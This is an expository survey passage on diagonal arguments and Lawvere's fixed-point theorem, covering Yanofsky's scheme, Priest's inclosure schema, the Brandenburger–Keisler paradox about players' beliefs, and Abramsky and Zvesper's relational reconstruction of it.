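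One of his less familiar cases comes from the logician Rohit Parikh. For a large number n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence C that is equivalent to "C has no proof shorter than n symbols". A consistent theory cannot have a proof of C that short, since the proof would make C false and the theory could then also prove C's negation. But only finitely many texts are shorter than n symbols, so checking them all gives a very long proof of C. The theory also has a *short* proof that C is provable, because if C had no proof at all, it would have none shorter than n symbols, and the search through short texts would then prove it.

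Yanofsky also applied the scheme to paradoxes of ordinary language. A common response to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", is to call it meaningless. Yanofsky models the strengthened liar, "this sentence is false or meaningless", with three values and an operation that sends "true" to "false" and both other values to "true". This operation has no fixed point, so the paradox remains even with "meaningless" as a third value.

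Yanofsky concluded that there are no paradoxes, only limitations, but he allowed that Richard's paradox was an exception. That paradox starts with a list of the English sentences that describe a real number between 0 and 1. Let E(x, y) be the y-th digit of the number that sentence x describes. The operation g(i) = 9 − i has no fixed point among the digits, so applying it to the diagonal digits E(n, n) gives the expansion of a number that no sentence on the list describes. Yet the instructions for building that number appear to be an English sentence that describes it. The diagonal argument shows that something is wrong with the list, but not what. He ended with a list of cases still to examine, including Adam Brandenburger's paradox about what Ann and Bob believe about each other.

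### How much does the theorem unify?

The main cases fit into one table:

| Result | X | V | E(x, y) | g | Outcome | What needs a separate proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | any set | 0 and 1 | is y in S_x? | flip | a subset is missing | nothing of substance |
| Russell | sets | 0 and 1 | is y in x? | flip | a property determines no set | nothing of substance |
| Tarski | numbers | sentences | formula x at y | negation | no formula defines the table | T can express substitution; for Gödel's theorem, also provability |
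| Turing | programs | 0 and 1 | does x halt on y? | flip | no program computes the table | a halting test would make E full |
| Diagonal lemma | formulas | sentences | x at the code of y | σ ↦ α(⌜σ⌝) | the needed row is present | T can express substitution |
| Kleene | programs | partial functions | function with number φ_x(y) | φ_v ↦ φ_{f(v)} | the needed row is present | programs can build and run programs |

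The strongest evidence for unification is that positive and negative results come from the same equation. The halting problem is the best example. No computable list of the total functions is complete, because completeness would imply U(k, k) = U(k, k) + 1, which is impossible when U(k, k) has a value. A computable list of the partial functions can be complete, and the same equation then shows that U(k, k) is undefined. This connection is easy to miss when the results are proved separately.

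The last column is the evidence against treating these results as just cases of the theorem. Higuchi calls the extra steps in the logical cases "the mathematical substance of the application". Yanofsky himself identified two facts as the key to self-reference: arithmetic can compute the code of a formula applied to its own code, and a program can compute the number of a program with some of its inputs filled in. Neither fact follows from Lawvere's theorem. The theorem also does not involve the notion of proof, so it cannot explain why a consistent T does not prove G.

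The last two rows have a more technical problem. Lawvere's theorem requires g to be a function on V, and in the diagonal lemma provably equivalent sentences are the same element of V. But distinct sentences have different codes even when they are equivalent. If α(y) is "y is the code of 0 = 0", then T proves α(⌜0 = 0⌝) and refutes α(⌜1 = 1⌝), although "0 = 0" and "1 = 1" are provably equivalent. So g is not well defined on V. Yanofsky defines it there anyway, while Higuchi avoids the problem by working directly with codes. Kleene's theorem has the same problem. Programs 5 and 9 may compute the same function, but a program that prints 5 computes a different function from one that prints 9. Letting V consist of program numbers would make g well defined, but then f(n) = n + 1 has no fixed point.

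Ikeda (2026), in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, concludes that Lawvere's theorem works well for negative results such as Tarski's but does not seem to cover positive ones such as the diagonal lemma and Kleene's theorem. Ikeda proves a different fixed-point theorem, which assumes that the system can compute the code of a substitution from the codes of its parts, and can also compute the code of a code. Given a predicate P, the theorem produces a sentence equivalent to P applied to that sentence's code. It allows equivalent sentences to have unrelated codes. The diagonal lemma follows, as does a version of Kleene's theorem for the lambda calculus. Neither Ikeda's theorem nor Lawvere's seems to imply the other in general. So the six rows of the table share a calculation, but Lawvere's theorem as he stated it covers only the first four.

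The scheme may also admit too much. Karimi and Salehi fit Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes into it. Let E(m, n) be 1 if every prime factor of n! + 1 is less than m, and 0 otherwise. For example, 4! + 1 = 25, so E(9, 4) = 1 and E(4, 4) = 0. No prime less than n divides n! + 1, so the diagonal is 0 throughout, and the flipped diagonal is 1 throughout. If some m were greater than every prime, row m would also be 1 throughout, which is impossible. The argument is valid, but the diagonal adds nothing to it, because E(m, m) = 0 already means that some prime is at least m. Karimi and Salehi suggest using the scheme to test whether an argument is diagonal, and Euclid's proof passes, which is a reason to doubt the test. Fitting a result into the table is informative only when it adds something to the result.

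### Priest's inclosure schema

The philosopher Graham Priest proposed a different common structure for the paradoxes, which he called an inclosure. It consists of a collection Ω, a property that Ω and some of its subcollections have, and an operation δ. For every subcollection S with the property, δ(S) belongs to Ω but not to S. Taking S to be Ω gives a contradiction. In Russell's paradox, Ω contains all sets, and δ(S) is the set of members of S that are not members of themselves.

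Priest uses the schema to argue that paradoxes of the same kind need the same kind of solution. His own solution is dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Lawvere's theorem gives no reason to prefer one solution, since one can give up either the full table or the assumption that the operation has no fixed point. Standard set theory gives up the full table. A dialetheist can keep the table and add a truth value "both true and false", which negation leaves unchanged.

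Karimi and Salehi derive the contradiction in Priest's schema from the diagonal argument, using a table with 0 all along the diagonal and 1 all along the row for Ω. The table for Euclid's theorem has the same form, so the derivation is only weak evidence that the two accounts share a structure. Weber's *In Search of a Uniform Solution* (2021) treats them as two possible explanations of the paradoxes. Weber accepts dialetheism but argues that true contradictions are local and not special to the limits of thought, where Priest places them.

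Critics of the schema raise objections much like the one from Euclid's theorem. In *The inclosure scheme and the solution to the paradoxes of self-reference*, Valor Abad argues that the schema gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for a paradox of self-reference, so a fault common to all inclosures would not explain the paradoxes. In *A Recipe for Paradox*, Ahmad argues that the schema groups the wrong paradoxes together because it is both too narrow and too broad.

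## The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

In their 2006 paper, Brandenburger and Keisler asked whether beliefs about beliefs in games lead to a paradox like Russell's. They found that one combination of beliefs is impossible for two players:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

In this sentence, a player's assumption is their strongest belief about the other player, the one that implies all their other beliefs about that player. If Bob believes only that Ann will choose up and that she expects him to choose left, his assumption is the conjunction of the two.

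Part of the sentence can be true without paradox. Holliday and Pacuit (2016) point out in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions* that Ann might be a contrarian who rejects whatever Bob believes, and Bob might believe this about her. So Bob can assume that Ann believes his assumption is wrong. The paradox arises when Ann believes that this is what Bob assumes, and we ask whether she believes that his assumption is wrong.

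- Suppose she does. She is aware of having this belief, and it is exactly what she thinks Bob assumes. In her view, then, Bob's assumption is right. If her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe that it is wrong.
- Suppose she does not. She is aware of that too. In her view, Bob assumes that she has a belief which she in fact lacks, so his assumption is wrong. That means she does believe that it is wrong.

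Both answers lead to a contradiction, so the combination is impossible. According to Holliday and Pacuit, the argument assumes that Ann's beliefs are consistent and closed under deduction, that she is never mistaken about what she believes, and that she is aware of every belief she has or lacks. One could reject this argument by denying that real people know their own beliefs this well, but that objection doesn't work against Brandenburger and Keisler's formal version, which involves only Ann's beliefs about Bob and Bob's beliefs about Ann.

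### Believes and assumes

A belief structure has a set U_a of states for Ann and a set U_b of states for Bob. When the structure describes a game, a state consists of a strategy and a type. The relation R_a(x, y) holds when Ann, in state x, considers Bob's state y possible, and R_b(y, x) holds when Bob, in state y, considers Ann's state x possible. Brandenburger and Keisler require that in every state, a player considers at least one of the other player's states possible. They also require that each player has at least one state in which they rule out some state of the other player.

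Here is a small example:

| State | Considers possible |
|---|---|
| a1 | b1 |
| a2 | b2 |
| b1 | a1 |
| b2 | a1 |

Let P be a set of Bob's states. The two notions differ by one arrow:

- x believes P if, for every y, R_a(x, y) → y ∈ P
- x assumes P if, for every y, R_a(x, y) ↔ y ∈ P

The definitions for Bob are the same with the players exchanged. State a1 assumes {b1} and believes both {b1} and {b1, b2}. In general, a state assumes exactly one set and believes that set and all its supersets, so we can speak of "Bob's assumption" but not of "Bob's belief".

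Bob's assumption in state y is a set of Ann's states. It is wrong about Ann in state x if x is not in the set, which means that y does not consider x possible. So "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" becomes a condition on x:

D(x): for every y, if R_a(x, y), then not R_b(y, x)

Brandenburger and Keisler call D the diagonal formula. In their translation, where "sees" stands for "considers possible", D means that Ann sees only states of Bob that cannot see her.

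In the example, a1 sees b1, and b1 sees a1, so D is false at a1. State a2 sees only b2, which sees only a1, so D is true at a2. The diagonal predicate is therefore {a2}. Both of Bob's states assume {a1}, so neither assumes {a2}. This makes {a2} a hole, which is Brandenburger and Keisler's term for a nonempty set of one player's states that no state of the other player assumes.

### Trying to fill the hole

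Giving Bob a third state b3, in which he considers only a2 possible, fills this particular hole. Ann doesn't consider b3 possible in any of her states, so D is still {a2}, and Bob assumes D in b3.

But "Bob assumes D" is now true only at b3, and no state of Ann assumes {b3} or even believes it. So we add a state a3 for Ann that considers only b3 possible. This is meant to be the state from the paradox, in which Ann believes that Bob assumes D. However, adding a3 can change D. Because a3 considers only b3 possible, D is true at a3 exactly when b3 does *not* consider a3 possible. But for b3 to assume D, it must consider a3 possible exactly when D is true at a3. If we leave b3 unchanged, D becomes {a2, a3} while b3 assumes only {a2}. If we let b3 also consider a3 possible, b3 assumes {a2, a3} but D is {a2}.

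The general proof has the same two cases. Suppose that, in an arbitrary belief structure, Ann believes in state x that Bob assumes D. Then Bob assumes D in every state y of his that Ann considers possible in x.

- If D is true at x, pick some y that x considers possible. By the definition of D, y does not consider x possible. But y assumes D, and x is in D, so y does consider x possible.
- If D is false at x, then x considers possible some y that considers x possible. Since y assumes D, it considers only states in D possible, so D is true at x.

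So no state of Ann, in any belief structure, believes that Bob assumes D.

### The theorem

The first-order language of a belief structure contains the formulas built from R_a, R_b and any other relations in the structure, using "and", "or", "not", "if" and the quantifiers "for every state" and "for some state". A formula with one free variable defines the set of states at which it is true. A belief structure is assumption-complete for a language if, for every nonempty set of Bob's states that the language can define, some state of Ann assumes that set, and likewise with the players exchanged. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem is:

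*No belief structure is assumption-complete for its own first-order language.*

The definition has to exclude the empty set, which no state assumes because every state considers something possible. The requirement that some states rule something out is also needed. If every state considered everything possible and the structure had no other relations, the only nonempty definable sets would be U_a and U_b. Every state of Bob would assume U_a and every state of Ann would assume U_b, so the structure would be complete.

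The two-case proof does not yet establish the theorem, because D might be empty. Suppose that in the four-state example b2 considers only a2 possible, instead of a1. Then each of Ann's states sees a state of Bob that sees it, and D is true nowhere. There is still a hole, but it is somewhere else: no state of Bob considers both a1 and a2 possible, so none assumes U_a. Brandenburger and Keisler show that every belief structure has a hole at one or more of these statements:

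1. a statement that is always true, about Ann or about Bob
2. Bob rules out nothing
3. Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
4. Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
5. Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong (D)
6. Bob assumes D

If there is no hole at the first four, some state x of Ann believes statement 4. Then D is true at x. Suppose it were false. Then x sees some y that sees x. Since x believes statement 4, y believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing. Since y sees x, x believes that Bob rules out nothing. Since x sees y, y rules out nothing. So y sees every state of Ann, and by y's belief, all of them believe that Bob rules out nothing. One of these states sees every state of Bob, because there is no hole at U_b. Hence no state of Bob rules anything out, which the definition of a belief structure forbids.

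So D is not empty. If some state of Bob assumes D, then statement 6 is true somewhere, and by the two-case proof no state of Ann believes statement 6. Statement 6 cannot be dropped from the list, because Brandenburger and Keisler construct a structure with no hole at any of the first five.

In 2003, Brandenburger used Cantor's theorem to prove a weaker result, that some nonempty set of one player's states is not assumed by any of the other's states. That argument counts all sets, but a language with countably many symbols defines only countably many, and infinitely many states are enough to assume all of those. If the formulas may not mention R_a or R_b, one can build a complete structure by listing the definable sets and choosing the players' beliefs to match. The holes established by the 2006 theorem appear because the formulas can also describe the players' beliefs, which are supposed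 to cover the sets those formulas define.

### Why belief alone is not enough

The impossibility disappears if Bob only believes D instead of assuming it. In the enlarged example where b3 considers only a2 possible and a3 considers only b3 possible, D is {a2, a3}. So b3 believes D, and a3 believes that Bob believes D. The first case of the proof fails because believing D only requires b3 to consider no state outside D possible. This lets b3 believe D while leaving out a3, which is in D.

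More generally, Brandenburger and Keisler show that there are structures in which, for each nonempty set of one player's states, some state of the other player believes that set. It is enough that for each state of one player, some state of the other considers only that state possible. A state that considers only one member of a set possible believes the set, though it usually assumes a smaller one.

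The theorem needs only belief on Ann's side, and this makes it stronger than a version that uses assumption. A state believes everything it assumes, so if Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D, she cannot assume it either. Brandenburger and Keisler also prove a version of the theorem for a modal language that has a symbol for D and operators for "assumes" but none for "believes". They left open whether a structure can be complete for the corresponding language with only the belief operators.

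The requirement must also hold for both players. It is easy to satisfy for one player by fixing Bob's states and giving Ann one state for each nonempty set of them. But Bob's states must then cover the sets definable among Ann's new states, and the hole appears there. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that the problem inherently involves several players.

Holliday and Pacuit disagree, arguing that the paradox comes from using a description, "Bob's assumption", to pick out a proposition, and that "the strangest proposition that Bob believes" would produce it equally well. This seems right for the verbal argument, since neither answer to the question about Ann depends on Bob's assumption being his *strongest* belief. But their derivation assumes that Ann is right about her own beliefs, an assumption that the proof about belief structures doesn't need, so their account explains the paradoxical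 sentence better than it explains the holes.

### Statements that players can think about but not assume

A game theorist builds a belief structure to describe the players. Brandenburger and Keisler ask whether the players could use the same tools. It seems arbitrary to let the analyst reason in first-order logic about what Ann and Bob believe while denying this to Ann and Bob. If the players do have the analyst's language, the theorem implies that they can think about some statements that they cannot assume. Brandenburger and Keisler call this a kind of basic limitation in the analysis of games.

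For most of the six statements, the limitation depends on the structure. Bob cannot assume D in the four-state example, but he can once the structure includes b3. The theorem guarantees only that the larger structure also has a hole somewhere. "Bob assumes D" is different, because Ann cannot believe it in any structure.

There are simpler statements that a person cannot believe, such as G. E. Moore's "It is raining but I don't believe it". Yamada (2026) compares this sentence with "Bob assumes D" in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Consistency of the person's beliefs is enough to make "Bob assumes D" unbelievable. For Moore's sentence, the person must also believe that they believe whatever they believe.

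Yamada still counts it as Moorean in a generalised sense, because it is a fixed point of the operation that turns a statement φ into "φ, and Ann does not believe φ". This classification gives little information, because every statement Ann can never believe is a fixed point of this operation. If she can never believe φ, adding "and Ann does not believe φ" changes nothing. Yamada's comparison of the mechanisms is more informative. The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox depends on Russell's kind of diagonalisation, whereas Moore's sentence depends on introspection.

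The impossibility also depends on the logic. In *A Yabloesque paradox in epistemic game theory*, Başkent (2018) uses a paraconsistent logic, where a contradiction does not imply every other statement, to construct a model in which the paradoxical statement is true. Priest takes the same approach to Russell's paradox. Başkent also gives a version for infinitely many players that is meant to avoid self-reference. He models it on Stephen Yablo's infinite list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are untrue.

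### Complete structures for a language without negation

Complete structures do exist for weaker languages. Brandenburger and Keisler define a positive language, which has "and", "or" and both quantifiers but not negation. The definition of "believes" contains an "if", which could bring negation back in, so they add "believes" and "assumes" as separate operators that apply only to positive formulas. They prove that for any finite or countable sets of strategies, some belief structure is assumption-complete for its positive language.

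The construction is topological. Let each player's types be the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, with two sequences close together if they agree for a long time at the start. This space has a continuous map onto every nonempty compact metric space. (A metric space is compact if every sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space.) If the strategy sets are compact, then so is the space of Bob's states, and the nonempty compact sets of his states also form a compact metric space, so there is a continuous map from Ann's types onto those sets. Let each type of Ann assume the set that the map assigns to it, and do the same for Bob. Every nonempty compact set then has a state that assumes it, and Brandenburger and Keisler show that positive formulas define only compact sets.

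The positive language of any such structure cannot express D, since otherwise one of the six statements would be a hole. The players can still express the negation of D, "Ann considers possible some state of Bob that considers her state possible", because it uses only "and" and "some". Abramsky and Zvesper later gave a more general explanation of why positive languages avoid the paradox.

Game theorists care about completeness because players often have to explain each other's behaviour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player, Ann, can end the game at once, with a payoff of 2 for both players, or go on to a second stage. Going on is rational only if she thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that Bob will choose left, and in that case her best choice is up. If Bob sees her go on and takes her to be rational, he can infer that she will choose up, so he chooses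 left. But if no state in the model gives Ann that belief about Bob, he cannot interpret her move as rational. A complete model contains the beliefs needed for such explanations.

Brandenburger and Keisler cite two results that rely on completeness. Battigalli and Siniscalchi used it to justify reasoning of the kind in this example. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better, and Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler used completeness to analyze repeatedly removing such strategies. In that later work, "assumes" has a probabilistic meaning. As they explain in *Fixed Points in Epistemic Game Theory*, Ann assumes an event if she treats it as infinitely more likely than its negation. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) describe the completeness requirement as standard in modern treatments of iterated dominance.

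Both earlier results avoid the impossibility theorem through topological conditions, which in effect restrict what the players can express. Brandenburger and Keisler asked whether a logic could impose such a restriction directly. The logic would have to be weak enough for every game to have a complete belief structure, but strong enough to express rationality and belief in rationality. Together, these two assumptions would have to yield the familiar solutions of games.

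## Abramsky and Zvesper's derivation of the paradox from Lawvere's theorem

Abramsky and Zvesper describe the cases in Yanofsky's survey as "one-person" results. The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox has two people and two tables, neither of which has a diagonal. Abramsky and Zvesper circulated their solution in 2010, then published it at a conference in 2012 and in a journal in 2015. They first restate Brandenburger and Keisler's proof as a positive lemma, then merge the two tables into one, which makes the paradox an ordinary case of Lawvere's theorem.

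### The Basic Lemma

Brandenburger and Keisler's two-case proof concerns one particular set of Ann's states, the diagonal predicate D. The same reasoning works for any set p of her states, and Abramsky and Zvesper call the result the Basic Lemma:

*Suppose that in state x₀ Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible, and believes that Bob assumes p. Then x₀ is in p exactly when x₀ considers possible some state of Bob that considers x₀ possible.*

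For one direction, suppose x₀ is in p, and take any state y that Ann considers possible in x₀. In y, Bob assumes p, so he considers every state in p possible, including x₀. For the other direction, suppose that in x₀ Ann considers possible some state y in which Bob considers x₀ possible. Since Bob assumes p in y, he considers only states in p possible, so x₀ is in p.

In the four-state example, Ann considers only b1 possible in state a1 and only b2 possible in state a2, while Bob considers only a1 possible in both of his states. Ann therefore believes in both of her states that Bob assumes {a1}. State a1 is in this set and Bob considers it possible in b1, while a2 is not in the set and Bob does not consider it possible in b2.

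Write q for the condition at the end of the lemma:

q(x): ∃y (R_a(x, y) ∧ R_b(y, x))

This condition does not involve p, so we can choose p in terms of q. Let g be any operation on truth values, and let p(x) be g(q(x)). If Ann, in some state x₀, believes that Bob assumes this p, then by the lemma q(x₀) is equivalent to g(q(x₀)), so q(x₀) is a fixed point of g. Abramsky and Zvesper call this result the BK fixpoint lemma. They warn that we must not use x₀ to define p, because we can look for x₀ only once we have p.

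With two truth values there are four operations g. The identity and the two constant operations have fixed points anyway, so the lemma gives nothing new for them. The fourth is negation, for which p is "not q", the diagonal predicate D. A state in which Ann believed that Bob assumes D would make q(x₀) equivalent to its own negation, so there is no such state.

### From two tables to one

The condition q(x) uses the same x at both ends, like a diagonal entry E(x, x). To find the rest of the table, let the two ends differ. Let E(x, x′) be 1 if x considers possible some state of Bob that considers x′ possible, and 0 otherwise. This is the composition of the relations R_a and R_b: it goes from one of Ann's states through Bob's states and back to Ann's. For the four-state example it gives

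| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | **1** | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | **0** |

The only route from a1 goes through b1 to a1, and the only route from a2 goes through b2 to a1, so both rows are 1, 0. The diagonal is also 1, 0. Flipping it gives 0, 1, which describes the set D = {a2} and is not one of the rows.

If Ann in state x₀ believes that Bob assumes p, every route from x₀ passes through a state of Bob that leads to exactly the states in p, so row x₀ of the composite table describes p. D is the flipped diagonal, so it cannot be a row, and Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes it. The argument excludes slightly more, because a row can describe p even if Bob assumes p in none of his states. For example, if Ann considers two of Bob's states possible, one of which assumes {a1} and the other {a2}, her row describes {a1, a2}. D cannot arise as a union of this kind either.

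The composite table also shows why the attempt to fill the hole failed. Adding b3, which considers only a2 possible, and a3, which considers only b3 possible, gives the table a third row and a third column. The new row is 0, 1, 0, and the flipped diagonal becomes 0, 1, 1. If b3 also considers a3 possible, the new row is 0, 1, 1, and the flipped diagonal becomes 0, 1, 0. If the last cell of the new row is v, the flipped diagonal ends in 1 − v, so the two never match. The same thing happened when we added the missing row to the nine-cell table.

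### Lawvere's theorem for relations

Lawvere's theorem is about maps into V, whereas beliefs are relations. For sets the difference is only one of notation, since a relation on X is a table of 0s and 1s. In other categories there may be no object of truth values to serve as V, so Abramsky and Zvesper restate the theorem for relations. A relation R on X is *very weakly point-surjective* if for every predicate p on X there is a point x such that R(x, x) holds exactly when p(x) does. Their relational version of Lawvere's theorem is:

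*If R is very weakly point-surjective, then every operation on truth values has a fixed point.*

For the proof, let p(x) be g(R(x, x)) and take the x that the condition provides. Then R(x, x) is equivalent to g(R(x, x)). By the Basic Lemma, the composite of R_a and R_b meets this condition if, for every p, Ann has a state in which she considers something possible and believes that Bob assumes p.

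The name "very weakly point-surjective" fits because the condition requires agreement in only one cell, whereas Lawvere's requires it along a whole row. The nine-cell table had the diagonal 0, 1, 1, and of the eight possible rows, only 1, 0, 0 agrees with it nowhere. In general, the flipped diagonal is the only predicate on a set that can violate the condition, so for a limited class of predicates, a relation on a set is very weakly point-surjective exactly when the class leaves it out.

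The reduction does not replace all of Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem, which concerns only *nonempty* sets. Take the variant of the four-state example in which D is empty because b2 considers only a2 possible. Its composite table is

| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | **1** | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | **1** |

The flipped diagonal, 0, 0, is not a row, but it describes the empty set, which does not count as a hole. The diagonal argument does not produce this structure's hole, at {a1, a2}. Lawvere's theorem therefore accounts for the paradoxical sentence, but the rest of the impossibility theorem depends on Brandenburger and Keisler's list of six statements.

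### Only "and" and "there is"

Abramsky and Zvesper next ask how much logic the argument requires. They write its assumptions as three rules, with c as a name for Ann's state x₀:

1. If R_a(c, y) and R_b(y, x), then p(x).
2. If R_a(c, y) and p(x), then R_b(y, x).
3. There is a y such that R_a(c, y).

Together, the first two rules mean that every state Ann considers possible in c assumes p. The definition of "assumes" contains "for every" and "if and only if", but both disappear when we split it into two rules that hold for all x and y. Each rule then has the form "if φ then ψ, for all values of the variables", where φ and ψ contain only atomic formulas, "and" and "there is". Logicians call the fragment made up of such statements regular logic.

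The Basic Lemma follows within this fragment. p(c) implies q(c) by rule 2 with x = c, using the y from rule 3. The converse follows from rule 1 with x = c. Neither direction uses negation, disjunction or the law of excluded middle. Negation comes in only afterwards, as one possible choice of g.

Regular logic can be interpreted in any regular category, which is roughly a category in which relations compose properly. *Subobjects* take the place of subsets, and a truth value is a subobject of the terminal object. For sets, the terminal object has one element and therefore two subsets: the empty set, which represents "false", and the whole set, which represents "true". Composing R_a with R_b requires the quantifier "there is", because a route from x to x′ passes through some state of Bob. Lawvere's argument for a single relation does not use this quantifier, so the two-person version requires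 somewhat more structure.

Abramsky and Zvesper's examples of regular categories include toposes, compact Hausdorff spaces, abelian categories and all the usual kinds of algebra. What the lemma gives varies a good deal among them:

- In a topos, excluded middle may fail, but negation still has no fixed point. Suppose a statement s were equivalent to its own negation. Assuming s gives a contradiction, which proves "not s", and hence s, which is again a contradiction. This proof does not use excluded middle. So although Bauer found full tables with many values by giving up that law, giving it up does not let Ann believe that Bob assumes D.
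- In compact Hausdorff spaces the subobjects are the closed subsets. The complement of a closed set is usually not closed, so negation is not an available operation. Only the identity and the two constant operations remain, and all three have fixed points. The paradox therefore does not arise.
- For groups, or for vector spaces, the terminal object has only one element and only one subobject. There is a single truth value, every operation leaves it fixed, and the lemma is trivial.

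The middle case is the useful one because it anticipates the topological structures that Brandenburger and Keisler had shown to be complete for positive languages.

In this general setting, an operation on truth values becomes a rule τ that turns each subobject of an object into a subobject of the same object. The rule must commute with substitution, a requirement known as naturality. For sets, this means that whether x belongs to τ(S) can depend only on whether x belongs to S. Higuchi, in the October 2026 edition of the survey, points out that this requirement is easy to overlook. Without it, the altered diagonal can be a row even though τ has no fixed point. This happens in the structure in which b2 considers only a2 possible, if τ reverses whether a1 belongs to a set and leaves a2 alone. This τ changes every set, so it has no fixed point. But the diagonal of the composite table describes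 {a1, a2}, which τ turns into {a2}, and {a2} is row a2. Because τ treats a1 and a2 differently, it does not come from an operation on truth values.

### Longer chains of belief

Nothing in the construction depends on there being only two players. Suppose that Ann has beliefs about Bob, Bob about Carol, and Carol about Ann. Composing the three relations again gives a table with Ann's states on both sides. Let D now be true at x if no route from x, through a state of Bob and then a state of Carol, returns to x. The impossible belief is then:

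*Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes D.*

Abramsky and Zvesper prove this for belief cycles of any length, in which every link is "believes" except the last, which is "assumes". If Ann holds this chain of beliefs about a set p in state x₀, then every route from x₀ leads to a state in which the last person assumes p. Row x₀ of the composite table therefore describes p, provided that at least one route exists.

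That proviso needs a condition at each link. Suppose Ann considers only one state of Bob possible, and in that state Bob considers no state of Carol possible. Then Bob believes every statement about Carol, since he considers no state possible in which it is false, and Ann believes that he does. Her row in the composite table is empty and no contradiction follows. Abramsky and Zvesper therefore require that Ann consider some state of Bob possible, that she believe Bob considers some state of Carol possible, and so on up to the last person. Yamada restated the result in modal logic in 2026, with a direct proof that splits into the same two cases as the original. That version assumes that everyone considers something possible in every state. This assumption is simpler but stronger than the argument needs, since only the states that Ann can reach from x₀ matter.

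The same person can appear more than once in a cycle. Going round twice, from Ann to Bob to Ann to Bob and back to Ann, gives another table and another impossible belief, that Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob assumes the predicate D₂. This predicate is true at x if no route of two full rounds returns to x. Each number of rounds gives a further statement of this kind.

The shortest cycle has one person and one link. Let R(x, x′) hold if Ann in state x considers it possible that her own state is x′. D is true at the states x in which Ann does not consider x possible, and there is no state in which she assumes D. Replacing "Ann in state x considers x′ possible" with "x′ is a member of x" turns this into Russell's paradox, so the one-person version of the Brandenburger–Keisler argument is Lawvere's theorem for relations.

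This seems to conflict with Brandenburger and Keisler's view that the problem inherently involves several players. They were right that satisfying the requirement for Ann alone is easy, but this is because, if only Ann's beliefs about Bob matter, the relation goes from her states to his and never back, so there is no diagonal. The number of people matters less than whether the chain of beliefs returns to the person it started from. Holliday and Pacuit also connect the paradox with a one-person paradox, but theirs is the Knower of David Kaplan and Richard Montague, which concerns a sentence equivalent to the statement that someone knows its negation. The Knower fits the verbal version of the argument, and Russell's paradox fits the version about states.

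### Why "believes" comes before "assumes"

Abramsky and Zvesper asked where the odd combination "believes that Bob assumes" comes from, and answered with a theorem about composing relations. Suppose that R is a relation from a set A to a set B, and that we have chosen a collection of nonempty predicates on each set.

- R is *assumption-complete* if for every chosen predicate p on B, some x in A considers possible exactly the members of p.
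- R is *belief-complete* if for every chosen p, some x in A considers at least one member of p possible and nothing outside p.

Now let S be a second relation, from B to C. By Abramsky and Zvesper's Composition Lemma, the composite relation from A to C is assumption-complete if R is belief-complete, S is assumption-complete, and, for each chosen predicate p on C, the members of B that assume p form a chosen predicate on B. The proof is short. For any chosen p, some members of B assume p, and some x in A considers at least one of those members possible and nothing else. S relates each member of B that x considers possible to exactly the members of p, so x assumes p under the composite relation.

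The lemma explains why belief is enough for Ann. All of Bob's states that assume p lead to the same set, so it makes no difference how many of them she considers possible, as long as she considers none of his other states possible. Bob, however, has to assume p, because the composite row must match p exactly. If he merely believes p, Ann's row may describe a smaller set. This happened in state b3, where Bob believed D but did not consider a3 possible. The row of a3 was 0, 1, 0, while D was 0, 1, 1. The two differ only in the diagonal cell, on which the contradiction depends.

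Abramsky and Zvesper also prove a converse. If composing R with every suitable S gives an assumption-complete relation, then R is belief-complete. Suppose R is not belief-complete, so that for some chosen p, R relates no x to members of p alone. Let C be {0, 1}, let S relate each member of p to 1 and everything else to 0, and let {1} be the only chosen predicate on C. S is assumption-complete, because any member of p assumes {1}. But the composite relates no x to 1 alone, so it is not assumption-complete. For instance, if R relates each of Ann's states to both b1 and b2, and p is {b1}, then the composite relates each of her states to both 0 and 1.

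So "believes" is the weakest condition on the earlier relation that works whatever relation follows it. For a given Bob, it is enough that Ann can believe each statement of the form "Bob assumes p", so the theorem does not show that belief-completeness is necessary for one particular pair of players. In the converse, S may lead to an artificial set of two answers, with predicates chosen to suit the proof, whereas Bob's beliefs lead back to Ann. Abramsky and Zvesper acknowledge that their proof relies on this choice of predicates, and they would have liked a more general version.

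### How complete structures survive

When the players' language has no negation, D is not among the predicates they have to be able to assume. Abramsky and Zvesper explain why no other predicate produces the paradox instead. Suppose that the truth values form a complete lattice, an ordered collection in which every set of values has a least upper bound. Every monotone operation g on the truth values then has a fixed point, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. To find one, let s be the least upper bound of all values u with u ≤ g(u). For each such u, u ≤ g(u) ≤ g(s), so s ≤ g(s). Applying g to both sides gives g(s) ≤ g(g(s)), so g(s) is one of the values u. Therefore g(s) ≤ s, and so g(s) = s.

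In a statement built with "and", "or" and the quantifiers, changing a part from false to true never makes the whole statement go from true to false, so every operation that a positive language can define is monotone. The fixpoint lemma then gives a fixed point rather than a contradiction. This removes the obstacle to complete structures but does not show that one exists.

To construct complete structures, Abramsky and Zvesper treat completeness as an equation. Let S_a and S_b be the players' sets of strategies, and T_a and T_b their sets of types. A state of Bob is a strategy together with a type, and likewise for Ann. They look for types such that

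T_a ≅ P(S_b × T_b) and T_b ≅ P(S_a × T_a),

where P(U) is the collection of sets of states that the players should be able to assume, and ≅ is a correspondence that works in both directions. Given a solution, let each of Ann's states consider possible exactly the states in the set that corresponds to its type. Every set in P then has a state that assumes it. P cannot contain all subsets, because by Cantor's theorem there would be more types for Ann than for Bob and more for Bob than for Ann.

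Computer scientists solve equations of this form with *final coalgebras*. A coalgebra here is any choice of types for both players, together with maps that assign each type a set in P. It is final if every other coalgebra has exactly one structure-preserving map into it. By Lambek's lemma, the assignments in a final coalgebra are correspondences of the required kind, so a final coalgebra solves the two equations.

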